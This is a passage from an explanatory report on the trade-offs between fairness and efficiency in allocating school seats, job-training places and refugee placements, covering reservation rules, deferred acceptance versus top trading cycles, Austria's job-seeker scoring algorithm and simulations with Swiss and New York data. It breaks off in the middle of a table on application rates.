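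India has run one of the world's largest affirmative action programmes since 1950, and it fills open seats before reserved ones. *The Over-and-Above Implementation of Reserve Policy in India* (2023) explains that this order leaves some reserved seats for people who might not otherwise get in.

The order in which seats are filled also matters when people belong to more than one group. Suppose a school has one seat reserved for a low-income student, one reserved for a disabled student, and one open seat that it fills last. Of its four ranked applicants, the first has a low income and a disability, the second has only a disability, the third has neither, and the fourth has only a low income. If the school fills the low-income seat first, the first applicant takes it, the second takes the disability seat, and the third beats the fourth to the open seat. If it fills the disability seat first,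 the first applicant takes it, the fourth takes the low-income seat, and the second beats the third to the open seat. Filling the low-income seat first therefore keeps out a low-income applicant. *Overlapping Reserves without a Common Priority* (2026), which applies its theory to school choice in Chile, notes that the order can reverse who gets in by changing who competes for the open seats.

A school also needs a policy for reserved seats that no eligible applicant wants. According to *How to De-Reserves Reserves* (2021), India's technical colleges open unfilled seats to everyone if they were reserved for "other backward classes" (an official category of disadvantaged communities) or for poorer applicants outside the other reserved groups, but not if they were reserved for scheduled castes or scheduled tribes. A 2008 Supreme Court ruling had instead directed leftover seats for other backward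 classes to general-category applicants, who have no reservation. The paper proves that no rule can follow that ruling as stated and also satisfy several basic principles, including filling open seats first and never penalising people for belonging to a reserved group. Under the ruling, an applicant from a scheduled caste could lose a leftover seat to a general-category applicant with a lower score, and would then have done better by not declaring their caste.

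## What does fairness cost in school assignment?

Fairness requirements rule out some assignments that would do more good. How much a district loses depends on what it means by efficiency. Economists usually call an assignment efficient if nobody could move to a school they rank higher without someone else moving to one they rank lower. A district might instead want the optimal allocation, which has the highest total of some outcome, such as test scores. (For job and training programmes, the outcome is more often employment or earnings.) These two aims can lead to very different assignments. In the New York simulations by Abdulkadiroglu and colleagues, the assignment with the highest predicted maths scores would send only 3 percent of students to a school they had listed.

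### When two students want to swap

After deferred acceptance assigns students to schools, some students may still be able to trade places and each get a school they prefer. In the earlier example with three students, deferred acceptance sends student 1 to school a, 2 to b and 3 to c. If students 1 and 2 swapped, each would get their first choice and student 3 would stay at c. But student 3 has higher priority at a than student 2, so the swap would create justified envy.

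No stable assignment in this example is efficient. Gale and Shapley proved that every student likes the result of deferred acceptance at least as much as any other stable assignment. Since the swap improves on deferred acceptance, it improves on every stable assignment. But stability and efficiency conflict only for some student preferences. If student 1 preferred a to b and student 2 preferred b to a, deferred acceptance would give both their first choice.

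Whether student 3's objection should block the swap is debatable. Student 3 goes to c in either case, so enforcing the priority denies two students their first choice without helping student 3. But parents may not accept that a child with lower priority got the seat their own child wanted. Their objection is stronger if priority comes from an exam than if it comes from a lottery number. *Minimalist Market Design* (2024) contrasts college placement in Turkey, where exam scores set the priorities and avoiding justified envy seemed indispensable, with school choice in the United States. By 2003, economists had documented the assignment rules in more than a dozen US districts, and none of those rules avoided justified envy.

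Top trading cycles is the best-known rule that puts efficiency first. With the same three students, it works as follows.

1. Each student points to their favourite school, and each school points to its highest-priority student. Student 1 points to b, while students 2 and 3 point to a. School a points to student 1, while b and c point to student 2.
2. The arrows always form at least one closed loop. Here, student 1 points to b, b points to student 2, student 2 points to a, and a points back to student 1.
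3. Everyone in the loop gets the school they are pointing to and leaves. Student 1 gets b and student 2 gets a.
4. The remaining students and schools repeat the process. Student 3 gets c.

In effect, students 1 and 2 trade priorities, because each has top priority at the school the other wants. Top trading cycles always produces an efficient assignment and gives students no reason to misreport their preferences. But student 2 gets into school a by using student 1's priority, and student 3 can reasonably object.

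Efficient rules differ in how much justified envy they create. *Experimental School Choice with Parents* (2026) describes a test market with seven schools in which deferred acceptance is inefficient. In that market, one efficient rule leaves two students with justified envy, and another leaves six. *Allocating Students to Schools* reports that when every school has one seat, no other efficient rule that keeps lists truthful can remove some of the cases of justified envy under top trading cycles without adding new ones. It warns that this guarantee is much weaker for schools with many seats. In a model with random preferences and priorities, top trading cycles creates almost as much justified envy in a large market as letting students choose in random order, which ignores priorities.

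Most districts with centralised school choice have adopted deferred acceptance. New Orleans used top trading cycles for a year and then switched to it. This is partly because top trading cycles is hard to explain to parents, and partly because parents may not tolerate violations of their children's priorities. The economists Yeon-Koo Che and Olivier Tercieux have proposed a compromise that runs deferred acceptance but makes the provisional places final whenever a student reaches a set number of applications. With a suitable limit, this comes close to both efficiency and stability in large markets.

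### How many students could gain

Abdulkadiroğlu, Pathak and Roth (2009), in *Strategy-proofness versus Efficiency in Matching with Indifferences*, measured how much stability worsens students' assignments in New York. They ran deferred acceptance 250 times, with different lottery numbers, on the lists that about 79,000 eighth graders submitted for the 2006–07 high school match.

Some of the inefficiency came from the lottery. Deferred acceptance treats a lottery number like any other priority, so it blocks some swaps that would violate only the lottery order. Allowing those swaps would move about 1,500 students (1.9 percent) to a school they preferred, without harming anyone or violating a real priority. If the city ignored real priorities as well, a further 4,300 students (5.5 percent) could gain, again without moving anyone to a school they liked less. But about 34,900 students (44 percent)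 would then have justified envy at one or more schools, roughly eight for each additional student who gains.

More than 90 percent of these conflicts involve programmes that rank at least some of their applicants. Such programmes might try to enrol preferred students outside the match. Under New York's previous system, some schools hid seats to fill later. In the years after the city adopted deferred acceptance, many popular programmes declared more seats. Townsend Harris High School, for example, took 216 students through the new match in its first year and 346 three years later. Respecting schools' rankings may therefore have helped increase the number of good places, a benefit that is not counted in a calculation that assumes fixed capacity.

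In Boston, giving up fairness would have helped very few children. Among about 2,900 applicants for elementary school places in 2006–07, allowing swaps blocked only by lottery numbers would have helped six or seven. Also ignoring real priorities would have helped, on average, fewer than one more. The economists think Boston families' preferences follow a different pattern, partly because of the city's geography and partly because the children are younger.

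New York can't collect even the 1,500 easier gains without giving some students a reason to lie. Suppose a district runs deferred acceptance on the three students and then carries out any swap that both students want. If student 1's real order is b, c, a, deferred acceptance sends 1 to c, 2 to b and 3 to a. Student 3 already has their first choice, so nobody can arrange a swap and student 1 stays at c. If student 1 claims to prefer a to c, deferred acceptance gives them a, which they can swap for b. The economists prove that this problem is general. No rule that keeps lists truthful can do at least as well as deferred acceptance for every student and better for some. (Top trading cycles keeps lists truthful, but it makes some students worse off than deferred acceptance would.)

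These losses are small compared with the gains from school choice. Abdulkadiroğlu, Agarwal and Pathak (2015) estimated students' preferences and compared New York's match with sending everyone to a neighbourhood school and with the assignment that gives the highest total satisfaction. The match achieved 80 percent of the possible gain over neighbourhood schools. Most of that gain came from coordinating offers across the city, and further changes to the algorithm mattered much less.

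### Using the strength of preferences

A ranked list doesn't show how much a student prefers one school to another, which limits what any rule based on rankings can achieve. In an invented example, three students apply to three schools with one seat each and value the schools as follows.

| | School A | School B | School C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student 1 | 1 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Student 2 | 1 | 0.1 | 0 |
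| Student 3 | 1 | 0.1 | 0 |

All three students submit the same ranking, so a rule that uses only rankings and treats identical lists alike must give each of them a one-in-three chance of each school. The expected value is 0.63 for student 1 and 0.37 for each of the others. A rule that uses how much each student values each school can assign student 1 to B and give the other two equal chances of going to A. Student 1 then gets 0.9, and the others each get 0.5 on average. Everyone is better off, and nobody would prefer another student's chances to their own.

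Eraslan, Fox and He (2026), in *Measuring the Welfare Gains from Cardinal-Preference Mechanisms in School Choice*, estimated these gains for 898 students and 11 high schools in Seattle. They compared rules that use the strength of students' preferences with probabilistic serial, a rule that turns students' rankings into chances of a place at each school. When capacity was the only restriction, using preference strength raised average welfare by 0.053, which is equivalent to moving 5.3 percentage points of the average student's chances from their worst school to their best.

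Exact envy-freeness kept 79 percent of this gain. Unlike the absence of justified envy, it ignores schools' priorities. The most restrictive rule was a pseudomarket, in which students receive equal budgets of artificial money and buy chances of admission at prices that are the same for everyone. The best results the economists could find under this rule gained only 0.002.

Envy-freeness reduces the total value of an assignment when two students want the same seat and one prefers it to the alternative more strongly. Suppose both value seat x at 1, but the first values seat y at 0.8 and the second values it at 0. Giving x to the second student produces a total of 1.8, but the first would envy them. Giving each student an equal chance at x removes the envy but reduces the expected total to 1.4.

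The restriction also makes lying less attractive. Without it, the first student could claim that y was worthless to get x. In a large market, a student who lies receives roughly the same chances as someone who honestly reports those values, and under an envy-free rule no student prefers another's chances to their own. Eraslan and colleagues prove that their envy-free rule keeps reports truthful in large markets if the welfare measure gives less weight to extra gains for students who are already doing well, but truthfulness can fail if the measure is a simple total.

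### Rewarding students who rank a school highly

Asking families to give every school a numerical rating may not be practical. Many admissions systems instead treat an applicant's high ranking of a school as a sign of enthusiasm or a good fit. Taiwan deducts points from a student's score at schools further down their list, and Trinity College in Toronto considers only applicants who rank it first. Such rules give families the same reason to misreport their preferences as Boston's old rule did.

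Echenique and Pereyra (2026), in *Optimal Incentive-Compatible Assignments with Endogenous School Priorities*, examine whether a district that chooses the priorities itself can favour students who rank a school highly and still keep students' lists truthful. They first consider deferred acceptance with a separate lottery at each school, where every school admits some lottery numbers and rejects others. They prove that this rule is best for the district only if the value of filling a seat doesn't depend on the preferences of the student who gets it. A district that cares about first choices can therefore do better. Students strictly prefer to tell the truth under deferred acceptance, so the district can shift some chances towards first-choice applicants before lying becomes worthwhile.

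Their formulas for two schools show how far a district can go. Suppose 60 students rank school A first and 40 rank school B first. Each school has 30 seats, and every student values their second choice at 80 percent of their first. The example starts from deferred acceptance with one lottery number per student.

| | Deferred acceptance | Best truthful adjustment | All seats to first-choice applicants |
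|---|---|---|---|
| Students who get their first choice | 54 | 57 | 60 |
| Chance of a place if A is first choice | 60% | 55% | 50% |
| Chance of a place if B is first choice | 60% | 67.5% | 75% |

If all the seats went to first-choice applicants, students who prefer A would have a 50 percent chance of getting in, for an expected value of 0.5. If they pretended to prefer B, they would have a 75 percent chance of a school worth 0.8 to them, for an expected value of 0.6. The district can remove this incentive to lie by reserving three of B's seats for students who rank A first. Honest and false lists then both have an expected value of 0.54 for these students.

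The adjustment is not obviously fair. Deferred acceptance gives everyone the same chance of a place, but the adjustment reduces that chance for students whose favourite school happens to be popular. It also requires the district to know how much students value their second choices. If that value were actually 90 percent instead of 80, students who prefer A would gain by lying.

### Maximising achievement

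A district that wants the highest test scores faces a different constraint. In their 2026 study of New York, Abdulkadiroglu and colleagues divide the score that student i would get at school j into three parts:

score<sub>ij</sub> = A<sub>i</sub> + Q<sub>j</sub> + M<sub>ij</sub>

A<sub>i</sub> is the student's ability, meaning their average result across all schools. Q<sub>j</sub> is the school's average effect on students. M<sub>ij</sub> is the match effect, or how much better or worse this student does at this school than the other two terms predict.

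If the same seats stay filled, moving students between schools can't change the total of A or Q, so any overall gain must come from better matches. Suppose school X raises scores by 0.2σ on average and school Y lowers them by 0.2σ. Student P does 0.05σ better than average at X and 0.05σ worse than average at Y, and the reverse is true for student R. If P moves from Y to X and R moves from X to Y, P gains 0.5σ and R loses 0.3σ. The difference in school quality cancels out, so the net gain of 0.2σ comes entirely from the match effects.

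The economists estimated these effects by comparing similar students who attended different schools. They used students' ranked lists to adjust for differences missing from school records. The variance of schools' average effects was more than ten times the variance of match effects, which leaves little to gain from rearranging students.

They then simulated four changes for about 62,000 students and 294 schools. The first three still use deferred acceptance, and the fourth assigns students directly with a linear program.

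| | Average gain in maths | Students at a school they listed | Students at schools at least 90% Black or Hispanic | Average distance to school |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current system | – | 87% | 46% | 3.1 miles |
| Families rank schools by effectiveness | 0.04σ | 20% | 48% | 5.9 miles |
| Schools rank students by expected benefit | 0.05σ | 80% | 50% | 3.4 miles |
| Both | 0.07σ | 3% | 75% | 9.3 miles |
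| Achievement-maximising assignment | 0.09σ | 3% | 75% | 9.4 miles |

Changing families' rankings produces only a small gain, largely because school capacity is limited. On average, the most effective school available would raise a student's score by 0.56σ more than the school the family ranks first. But if every family ranked schools by effectiveness, they would all compete for the same few schools, which would have no more seats than before.

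Changing how schools rank students produces more than half of the maximum gain, and most students still attend a school they listed. But the predictions used to make those rankings rely on race and gender as well as earlier maths scores, and the economists describe the law on race-based admissions as uncertain.

The achievement-maximising assignment would help low-scoring students most, because the most effective schools are especially good for them. The lowest-scoring quarter would gain 0.18σ and everyone else 0.06σ. The economists also simulated giving that quarter first claim on every seat, and having each group keep its current seats.

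| Average gain in maths | Lowest-scoring quarter | Everyone else | All students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximise the overall average | 0.18σ | 0.06σ | 0.090σ |
| Lowest-scoring quarter first | 0.41σ | −0.03σ | 0.088σ |
| Each group keeps its current seats | 0.04σ | 0.09σ | 0.077σ |

Putting the lowest-scoring quarter of students first would lower the city's average achievement by only 0.002σ. Other students would lose access to effective schools, although their graduation and college attendance would hardly change. Fairness to low-scoring students can also conflict with integration, since the achievement-maximising assignment would raise the share of students in schools that are at least 90 percent Black or Hispanic from 46 to 75 percent.

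The 0.41σ estimate is less secure than the 0.09σ one because it depends more on the assumption that schools' effects stay fixed. If the influence of classmates is proportional to their average characteristics, it cancels out across the city but not within each group.

The shortage of seats at effective schools limits what any reassignment of students can achieve, so Abdulkadiroglu and colleagues prefer to change the supply of schools. In one simulation, they closed the least effective schools and added the same number of seats at the most effective ones. Closing 13 percent of schools matched the full 0.09σ gain, and 65 percent of students stayed at the same school, compared with 1 percent under the achievement-maximising assignment. New York closed 14 percent of these schools between 2008 and 2017. The model predicts that those closures would have produced a gain of 0.08σ if the lost seats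 had been replaced at the most effective schools.

This comparison depends on whether effective schools can grow without getting worse. If the seats went to all the remaining schools in proportion to their size, the city would have to close 76 schools instead of 39 to achieve the same gain. Closures can also meet strong local opposition. The schools New York closed were no less popular than other schools with similar results.

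### What these estimates hold fixed

All of these results assume a fixed applicant pool, and most also assume fixed preferences or lists. The 2009 count of New York students who could gain uses the lists that families submitted under deferred acceptance. Abdulkadiroğlu, Pathak and Roth note that the further 4,300 gains are possible only if participation does not fall under an unstable rule. Eraslan and colleagues apply every rule to the same 898 students and their estimated preferences.

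In the 2026 New York simulations, families' lists change only where the economists replace them with a ranking of schools by effectiveness. Echenique and Pereyra let students choose which list to submit, but their model has a fixed mix of students and preferences, and nobody moves house or leaves for a private school.

The assumption that applications stay fixed matters most for the policies that make the largest changes. If families left a district that reassigned their children, as some did under court-ordered busing, the district would lose students whose scores the simulation had counted. Families' responses can also reduce the welfare loss from a policy. Seattle reintroduced neighbourhood schools in 2010, and Han and Idoux (2025), in *Equilibrium Effects of Neighborhood Schools*, estimate that families limited their losses by moving house.

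## What does fairness cost when people are matched to jobs and training?

Public employment services have too few places on good training courses, much as school districts have too few seats at effective schools. Unlike employers and job websites, which deal with whoever applies or visits, employment services mostly deal with people who have little choice about being there. Zezulka and Genin (2024), in *From the Fair Distribution of Predictions to the Fair Distribution of Social Goods*, note that since the 1990s many rich countries have made unemployment benefits conditional on attending programmes such as job training or CV workshops. In Switzerland, a caseworker picks the programme and the job seeker can't refuse it. Researchers therefore usually measure the cost of fairness in this setting by its effect on employment, rather than by how many people get their first choice.

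### Highest risk or largest benefit

Many employment services predict each newly unemployed person's risk of staying out of work for a long time, usually more than a year. The service in Flanders, the Dutch-speaking part of Belgium, uses these scores to contact the people at highest risk first. But a risk score doesn't show which course, if any, would help someone most. In *Inequality-Averse Outcome-Based Matching*, Körtner and Bach (2026) study the alternative of choosing the assignment with the highest predicted total outcome, as Switzerland does when it places refugees.

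Suppose two job seekers compete for one place on a course.

| Expected months in work over two years | Without the course | With the course | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person A | 4 | 6 | 2 |
| Person B | 12 | 15 | 3 |

Person A has the higher risk of long-term unemployment, but person B would gain more from the course. If the service helps the people at highest risk first, A gets the place and the two people work a total of 18 months. If the service maximises employment, B gets the place and they work a total of 19 months. Giving the place to B also widens the gap in months worked from 8 to 11, while giving it to A would narrow the gap to 6.

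A risk score can indicate how much someone would benefit from a programme only if risk and benefit are related in a known way. Supporters of Austria's scoring system argued that people with very good prospects would find work anyway, and that expensive programmes would do little for people with very poor prospects. Zezulka and Genin object that nobody had shown risk scores to be a reliable measure of how well a programme works. Some people may appear to have very poor prospects only because similar people in the past were sent to programmes that didn't help.

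### Austria's three groups

Austria's public employment service, the AMS, began developing its system in 2016 and planned to make it compulsory for advisers from January 2021. *Ro 2021/04/0010-11* (2023), a judgment of Austria's Higher Administrative Court, describes a model that estimated a person's chance of being employed for a certain number of days within a certain period. The model used ten facts: age group, gender, country group, education, health impairments, care duties, occupation, earlier career, the regional job market, and how long the service had been handling the case. It took no account of motivation, addiction, debt or housing.

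The score put each job seeker into one of three groups:

- People with high chances were likely to find work within six months, so the service would concentrate on placing them quickly.
- People with low chances had poor prospects over the next two years. According to PPC Land, a trade news site, they could still use 90 to 95 percent of support measures, but not expensive specialised training.
- Everyone else had medium chances and would receive the most support.

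Critics objected particularly to how the system treated care duties. These lowered a woman's score but not a man's, which the system's defenders said reflected the "harsh reality" of who does the caring. Zezulka and Genin worry that a service that withholds help from people with low scores would penalise women a second time for this work. But the effect would depend on which boundary a woman crossed. A lower score could move her from the medium group to the low one, where she would lose a training course, or from the high group to the medium one, where she would get more help.

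The data protection authority banned the system in August 2020, effective January 2021. It argued that the law did not clearly authorise this kind of profiling. It also argued that advisers with little time for each interview might routinely accept the score, in which case the system could amount to automated decision-making, which European data protection law restricts. The AMS replied that advisers made the final decision and that the score was only a starting point for a conversation with the job seeker.

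The Federal Administrative Court overturned the ban in December 2020, and the Higher Administrative Court set that decision aside in December 2023. In September 2025, the Federal Administrative Court overturned the ban again. PPC Land reports that the court was satisfied with the advisers' training and with their power to correct a score, which the software could not then change back. Offices also monitored whether advisers were accepting scores without checking them.

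Eurofound's *Austrian Court (BVwG) rules Public Employment Service (AMS) Algorithm Complies with GDPR* (2025) notes that the authority could still try an extraordinary appeal. It also describes the ruling as supporting continued use of the system, although the system no longer exists. The AMS had to delete its data in 2020 and lost almost all of the roughly €2.5 million invested, according to VOL.AT's *Court Sides with AMS on Algorithm*. AMS head Johannes Kopf said that the tool would have made support faster and more effective, but that the service would not revive it.

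The 2023 judgment still matters for other systems. In January 2026, Austria's data protection authority, the Datenschutzbehörde (2026), cited it for the principle that any law permitting automated decisions must include safeguards for the people affected.

These rulings concerned data protection and the role of advisers, not whether the scores were fair to women. The power to override a score also offers limited protection if people rarely use it, as in the Swiss refugee trial.

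### What fair scores did to a gender gap

Zezulka and Genin tested the reasoning behind the Flemish and Austrian policies on Swiss records of about 100,000 people registered as unemployed in 2003. Long-term unemployment was more common among women (43.6 percent) than men (39.7 percent). After restricting the data to German-speaking cantons, they used half of the remaining records to train their models and the other half, 32,148 people, for a four-step simulation.

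1. Estimate how each of six programmes would change each person's chance of still being unemployed a year after it started.
2. Give each person a risk score, with or without a fairness constraint.
3. Put everyone in order of priority. The Flemish-style policy starts with the highest risk and works down. The Austrian-style policy does the same for people between the 30th and 70th percentiles of risk, then adds everyone else in random order.
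4. Go down the list and give each person either the most effective programme with a free place or a random one.

One of the fairness constraints was demographic parity, which here means predicting long-term unemployment for equal shares of men and women. The other was equal opportunity, a looser version of equalised odds. It requires the model to identify in advance the same share of the men and of the women who become long-term unemployed. Without a constraint, that share was 17 percentage points higher for women.

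The table shows long-term unemployment under the Flemish-style policy when people get the most effective programme available.

| | Women | Men | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the policy | 43.6% | 39.7% | 3.9 |
| Unconstrained scores | 40.4% | 37.2% | 3.2 |
| Equal opportunity | 40.9% | 36.8% | 4.1 |
| Unconstrained scores, five times the places | 35.1% | 34.2% | 0.9 |
| Equal opportunity, five times the places | 36.2% | 33.2% | 3.0 |

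Both versions of the scores reduced unemployment for men and women, but only the unconstrained scores narrowed the gap between them with the existing number of places. Women's actual risk was higher, so the unconstrained scores gave them more of the places on effective courses. The constraint made women's scores more similar to men's, which understated women's risk and gave men and women roughly equal shares of those places. Demographic parity also left a larger gap than the unconstrained scores.

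Zezulka and Genin conclude that fairness constraints also make it harder to reduce unemployment overall. In this comparison, though, the constraint mostly moved the benefit from women to men. Women made up about 44 percent of the sample, so the overall rate is about 38.6 percent with or without equal opportunity. The gap also grew only slightly, from 3.9 to 4.1 points, and the simulation does not account for uncertainty in the estimated effects of the programmes. The difference is much larger and harder to dismiss when there are five times as many places.

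The Austrian-style policy did no better than the Flemish one. With unconstrained scores, both produced an overall rate of 38.6 percent, but the gender gap was slightly larger under the Austrian-style policy, at 3.4 points. This is evidence against the claim that putting the people at highest risk last makes a service more efficient. It is weaker evidence about the actual Austrian system, which left most support open to the low group and let advisers overrule the score.

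The choice of programme mattered more than the choice of priority list. Giving people the most effective programme available, instead of a random one, lowered overall long-term unemployment by about 1.5 points, or by about 3.7 points when there were five times as many places. Vocational and computer courses each reduced the risk of long-term unemployment by about 11 points on average. Job search programmes, by far the most common kind, raised it by about 3 points, so a high place on the list was not always an advantage.

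### Why a score can be fair in training and unfair in use

Most fairness criteria describe a model's predictions on its training data. Zezulka and Genin call this retrospective fairness. They propose judging prospective fairness instead, by comparing inequality before an agency starts using the model with the inequality likely to follow. For job seekers, that could mean comparing the current gender gap in long-term unemployment with the gap expected once the model is in use.

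A prediction can meet a fairness criterion before an agency acts on it and fail afterward, because the agency uses the prediction to change what happens to people. Suppose a model labels 100 women and 100 men as high risk, and under the old policy 60 people in each group would become long-term unemployed. The label is equally accurate for both groups, so it satisfies predictive parity. The agency then sends everyone with the label on a course, which reduces the number to 40 among the women and 50 among the men. The label is now more accurate for the men, so predictive parity fails. It would still hold only if the course helped both groups by the same amount.

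Zezulka and Genin cite a proof by Alan Mishler and Niccolò Dalmasso that a model satisfying predictive parity or equalised odds in training must violate that criterion after deployment. This happens because the model changes the agency's decisions, as it is meant to. Violating the criterion is not necessarily bad. In the example, both groups are better off, and the label became less accurate for the group that gained more.

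Some criteria avoid this problem. Demographic parity uses only the predictions, so a change in outcomes doesn't affect it. Nor does it affect individual fairness, as long as the measure of similarity stays the same. One can also define the outcome as what would happen to a person under a particular decision, such as receiving no training. But a model can satisfy any of these criteria while the agency's policy widens the gap in employment.

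To predict that gap before deployment, Zezulka and Genin combine old records with a description of the new policy. For each group,

new unemployment rate = Σ<sub>x</sub> Σ<sub>d</sub> s<sub>x</sub> × q<sub>xd</sub> × r<sub>xd</sub>

where s<sub>x</sub> is the share of the group with characteristics x, q<sub>xd</sub> is the chance that the new policy sends such people to programme d, and r<sub>xd</sub> is their past rate of long-term unemployment in that programme. Suppose half of the women have no qualifications, and 60 percent of them become long-term unemployed without a course but only 40 percent with one. If a new policy gives a quarter of them the course, their rate will be 55 percent. If the rate for the other half stays at 30 percent, the new rate for all women is 42.5 percent.

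The calculation relies on four main assumptions:

- The records include everything that influenced both the caseworker's choice and the person's chance of finding work.
- The new policy doesn't send people to a programme that nobody like them has attended before.
- Each programme works as well as it did when different people, or more people, take part.
- The same kinds of people become unemployed as before.

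The third assumption fails if a course helps its trainees get jobs that other job seekers would otherwise have had. This matters most for the results with five times as many places, because many more trainees would be competing for work. Zezulka and Genin acknowledge that the fourth assumption is not strictly true, because some people the service helps into work will later lose their jobs and return. They expect the effect to be small, since far more people are employed than unemployed. In the earlier notation, they assume D(f) equals D(f<sub>0</sub>). This assumption is easier to defend for compulsory programmes than for school choice.

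### Giving more weight to people who are worse off

Another approach to fairness is to change what the agency maximises instead of constraining the predictions. Matching people by predicted benefit can widen inequality when the largest gains go to people who were already doing well, as with person B in the earlier example. To address this, Körtner and Bach draw on prioritarianism, the view that a benefit matters more when the recipient is worse off.

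If m<sub>i</sub> is the number of months that person i is expected to work under an assignment, the agency chooses the assignment that maximises

Σ<sub>i</sub> m<sub>i</sub><sup>1−ε</sup> / (1 − ε)

within the capacity of each programme. When ε is exactly 1, the logarithm of m<sub>i</sub> replaces the fraction. The parameter ε sets how strongly the agency favours people who are worse off. At ε = 0, every month counts equally. At ε = 1, an extra month for someone who would work 4 months counts three times as much as one for someone who would work 12. As ε grows without limit, the agency comes close to caring only about the person with the worst outcome.

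With the two job seekers from earlier, the totals are:

| | Course goes to A | Course goes to B | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| ε = 0 | 18.00 | 19.00 | B |
| ε = 0.5 | 11.83 | 11.75 | A |
| ε = 1 | 4.28 | 4.09 | A |

Totals can be compared only within a row. Raising ε from 0 to 0.5 moves the place from B to A and loses one of 19 months of employment.

Körtner and Bach applied the formula to the same Swiss data, using 62,475 job seekers and four kinds of programme. They kept the number of places at or below the actual number, and most people received no programme. The table shows the average gain in months of employment, compared with giving nobody a programme, for each quarter of job seekers, grouped by how long they would be expected to work without one.

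| | Worst-off quarter | Second quarter | Third quarter | Best-off quarter | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ε = 0 | 1.91 | 1.02 | 0.53 | 0.17 | 0.90 |
| ε = 0.5 | 2.27 | 0.89 | 0.34 | 0.06 | 0.89 |
| ε = 1 | 2.48 | 0.71 | 0.19 | 0.03 | 0.85 |

At ε = 1, the worst-off quarter gains more than half a month of extra work per person. The average gain across all job seekers falls by 0.05 months (about a day and a half), which is roughly 6 percent of the programmes' benefit. At ε = 0.5, the loss is only about 1 percent. Only 6 percent of job seekers get a different assignment at ε = 1 than at ε = 0.

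The loss from requiring fairness is small because the programmes happened to help disadvantaged people most. Vocational training added an average of 6.4 months of work for the worst-off quarter and slightly reduced employment for the best-off quarter. Ordinary matching therefore already favoured the worst-off and did not have the unequal effect that motivates the paper.

To see how much this matters, Körtner and Bach replaced the real programmes with one invented programme and varied who gained from it. At ε = 1, the average gain fell by 2 percent when the programme mostly helped the worse-off, by 10.5 percent when its effects were unrelated to people's prospects, and by 23 percent when it mostly helped the better-off. Giving disadvantaged people priority will not produce large gains if an agency's programmes do little for them.

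Helping the worst-off can also conflict with giving groups equal benefits. Körtner and Bach compared foreign citizens whose first language was not German, French or Italian with everyone else. The foreign group had poorer prospects. Its average gain rose from 1.09 months at ε = 0 to 1.47 at ε = 1, while the other group's fell from 0.84 to 0.64. Kirk Bansak and Linna Martén have suggested applying the four-fifths rule to such gains. The assignment fails that test at both settings, with a ratio of 77 percent at ε = 0 and 44 percent at ε = 1. But equal gains would leave the original gap between the groups in place, which is hard to justify if the policy is meant to reduce inequality.

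All of these gains are predictions. Körtner and Bach use the same estimates to choose assignments and to evaluate them, so the winner's curse described earlier could make the benefits look larger than they are. Their confidence intervals also don't account for errors in the underlying models.

### Group guarantees in refugee placement

Refugee placement raises a similar problem, because the places where refugees find work most easily have limited capacity. *Group fairness in dynamic refugee assignment* (Freund, Lykouris and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with two groups of 50 refugees and two locations with room for 50 each. Members of group A have a 90 percent chance of finding work in location 1 and a 70 percent chance in location 2. For group B, the chances are 20 and 10 percent.

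| Expected number in work | Group A | Group B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest total (all of A to location 1) | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| Half of each group to each location | 40 | 7.5 | 47.5 |
| Best result for group B (all of B to location 1) | 35 | 10 | 45 |

Location 1 raises the chance of employment by 20 percentage points for group A and 10 for group B, so maximising employment gives every place there to group A, even though location 1 would double group B's chances.

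Freund and colleagues let policymakers set a minimum average employment rate for each group. The minimum could be, for example, the rate the group would achieve under random placement or with a proportional share of the places in each location. The algorithm then maximises total employment while trying to meet every group's minimum.

Because refugees arrive one at a time, the algorithm estimates how useful each location's places are likely to be for future arrivals and weighs that against the refugee's predicted chance of finding work there. Freund and colleagues multiply the predicted chances of groups that might miss their minimum by a number above 1, which helps those groups get places in the locations they need most.

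This method works well for large groups, but it can fail small ones, such as refugees from a country that sends few people. A second version reserves some places in every location and occasionally uses one to give a refugee from a struggling group the best available placement, whatever its price. In simulations with data from the United States and the Netherlands, this version approximately met the minimums for every group.

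The first version reduced total employment by about 0 to 1 percent compared with placement without group guarantees, and the second reduced it by up to about another 1 percent. The paper's abstract gives a wider range, about 1 to 5 percent. The losses are smaller than the 5 to 10 percent in the two-location example, probably because real refugees in the same group differ. An algorithm can often help a group by changing the placements of people for whom location makes little difference. The simulations treat the predicted employment chances as completely accurate, which no agency can count on.

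The Swiss trial found that optimising placements raised employment by 2.2 percentage points. It did not measure the effect of guarantees for groups, but its results help put the simulated losses in proportion. Losing 1 percent of the optimised group's employment would reduce the gain by about 0.25 points, or a ninth. Losing 5 percent would reduce it by about 1.2 points, or more than half.

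## Is a rule fair if some people never apply?

Employers and selective schools rarely record who could have applied but didn't. A rule can therefore keep qualified people away and still produce equal admission rates across groups.

### The decision to apply

In a simple model, a person applies when

q × v > c

where q is the chance of success they believe they have, v is how much more the place is worth to them than their next-best option, and c is the cost of applying, including fees and time.

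Suppose four students are equally qualified. Each would have a 40 percent chance of a place if the selectors treated them fairly, and each values a place at $400.

| | Believed chance | Expected benefit | Cost of applying | Applies? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knows the real odds | 40% | $160 | $100 | Yes |
| Underestimates their chances | 20% | $80 | $100 | No |
| Expects biased selectors | 20% | $80 | $100 | No |
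| Has a parent who would lose a day's pay | 40% | $160 | $180 | No |

The three students who stay away don't appear in the school's admission statistics because they never applied. Publishing accurate odds would encourage the student who underestimates their chances to apply. A promise to hide names from the selectors might encourage the one who expects bias, if they believe the promise. If $60 of the cost is a fee, abolishing the fee would be enough to make all three apply.

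An application fee can also be useful. Someone who correctly expects a 10 percent chance of admission would be paying $100 for an expected benefit of $40, so not applying is sensible and saves the school some work. But the same fee is a heavier burden for a poor family than for a rich one, so it doesn't deter only people with little chance of admission.

Some people don't apply because they prefer another school or job. That is hard to call unfair unless the rule is part of why they prefer it. For example, a place may be worth less to a student who expects to be the only member of their group in the class.

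### Equal rates among applicants

Suppose groups A and B each have 1,000 eligible people, and a school has 450 seats. From group A, 600 people apply, and from group B, 300. The school admits half of each group's applicants, which satisfies demographic parity among applicants. Among eligible people, however, 30 percent of A and 15 percent of B get a seat, because

share of eligible people admitted = share who apply × share of applicants admitted.

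Now suppose another 300 people from group B apply, and the school still admits the same share of each group's applicants.

| | A at first | B at first | A later | B later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eligible people | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Applicants | 600 | 300 | 600 | 600 |
| Admitted | 300 | 150 | 225 | 225 |
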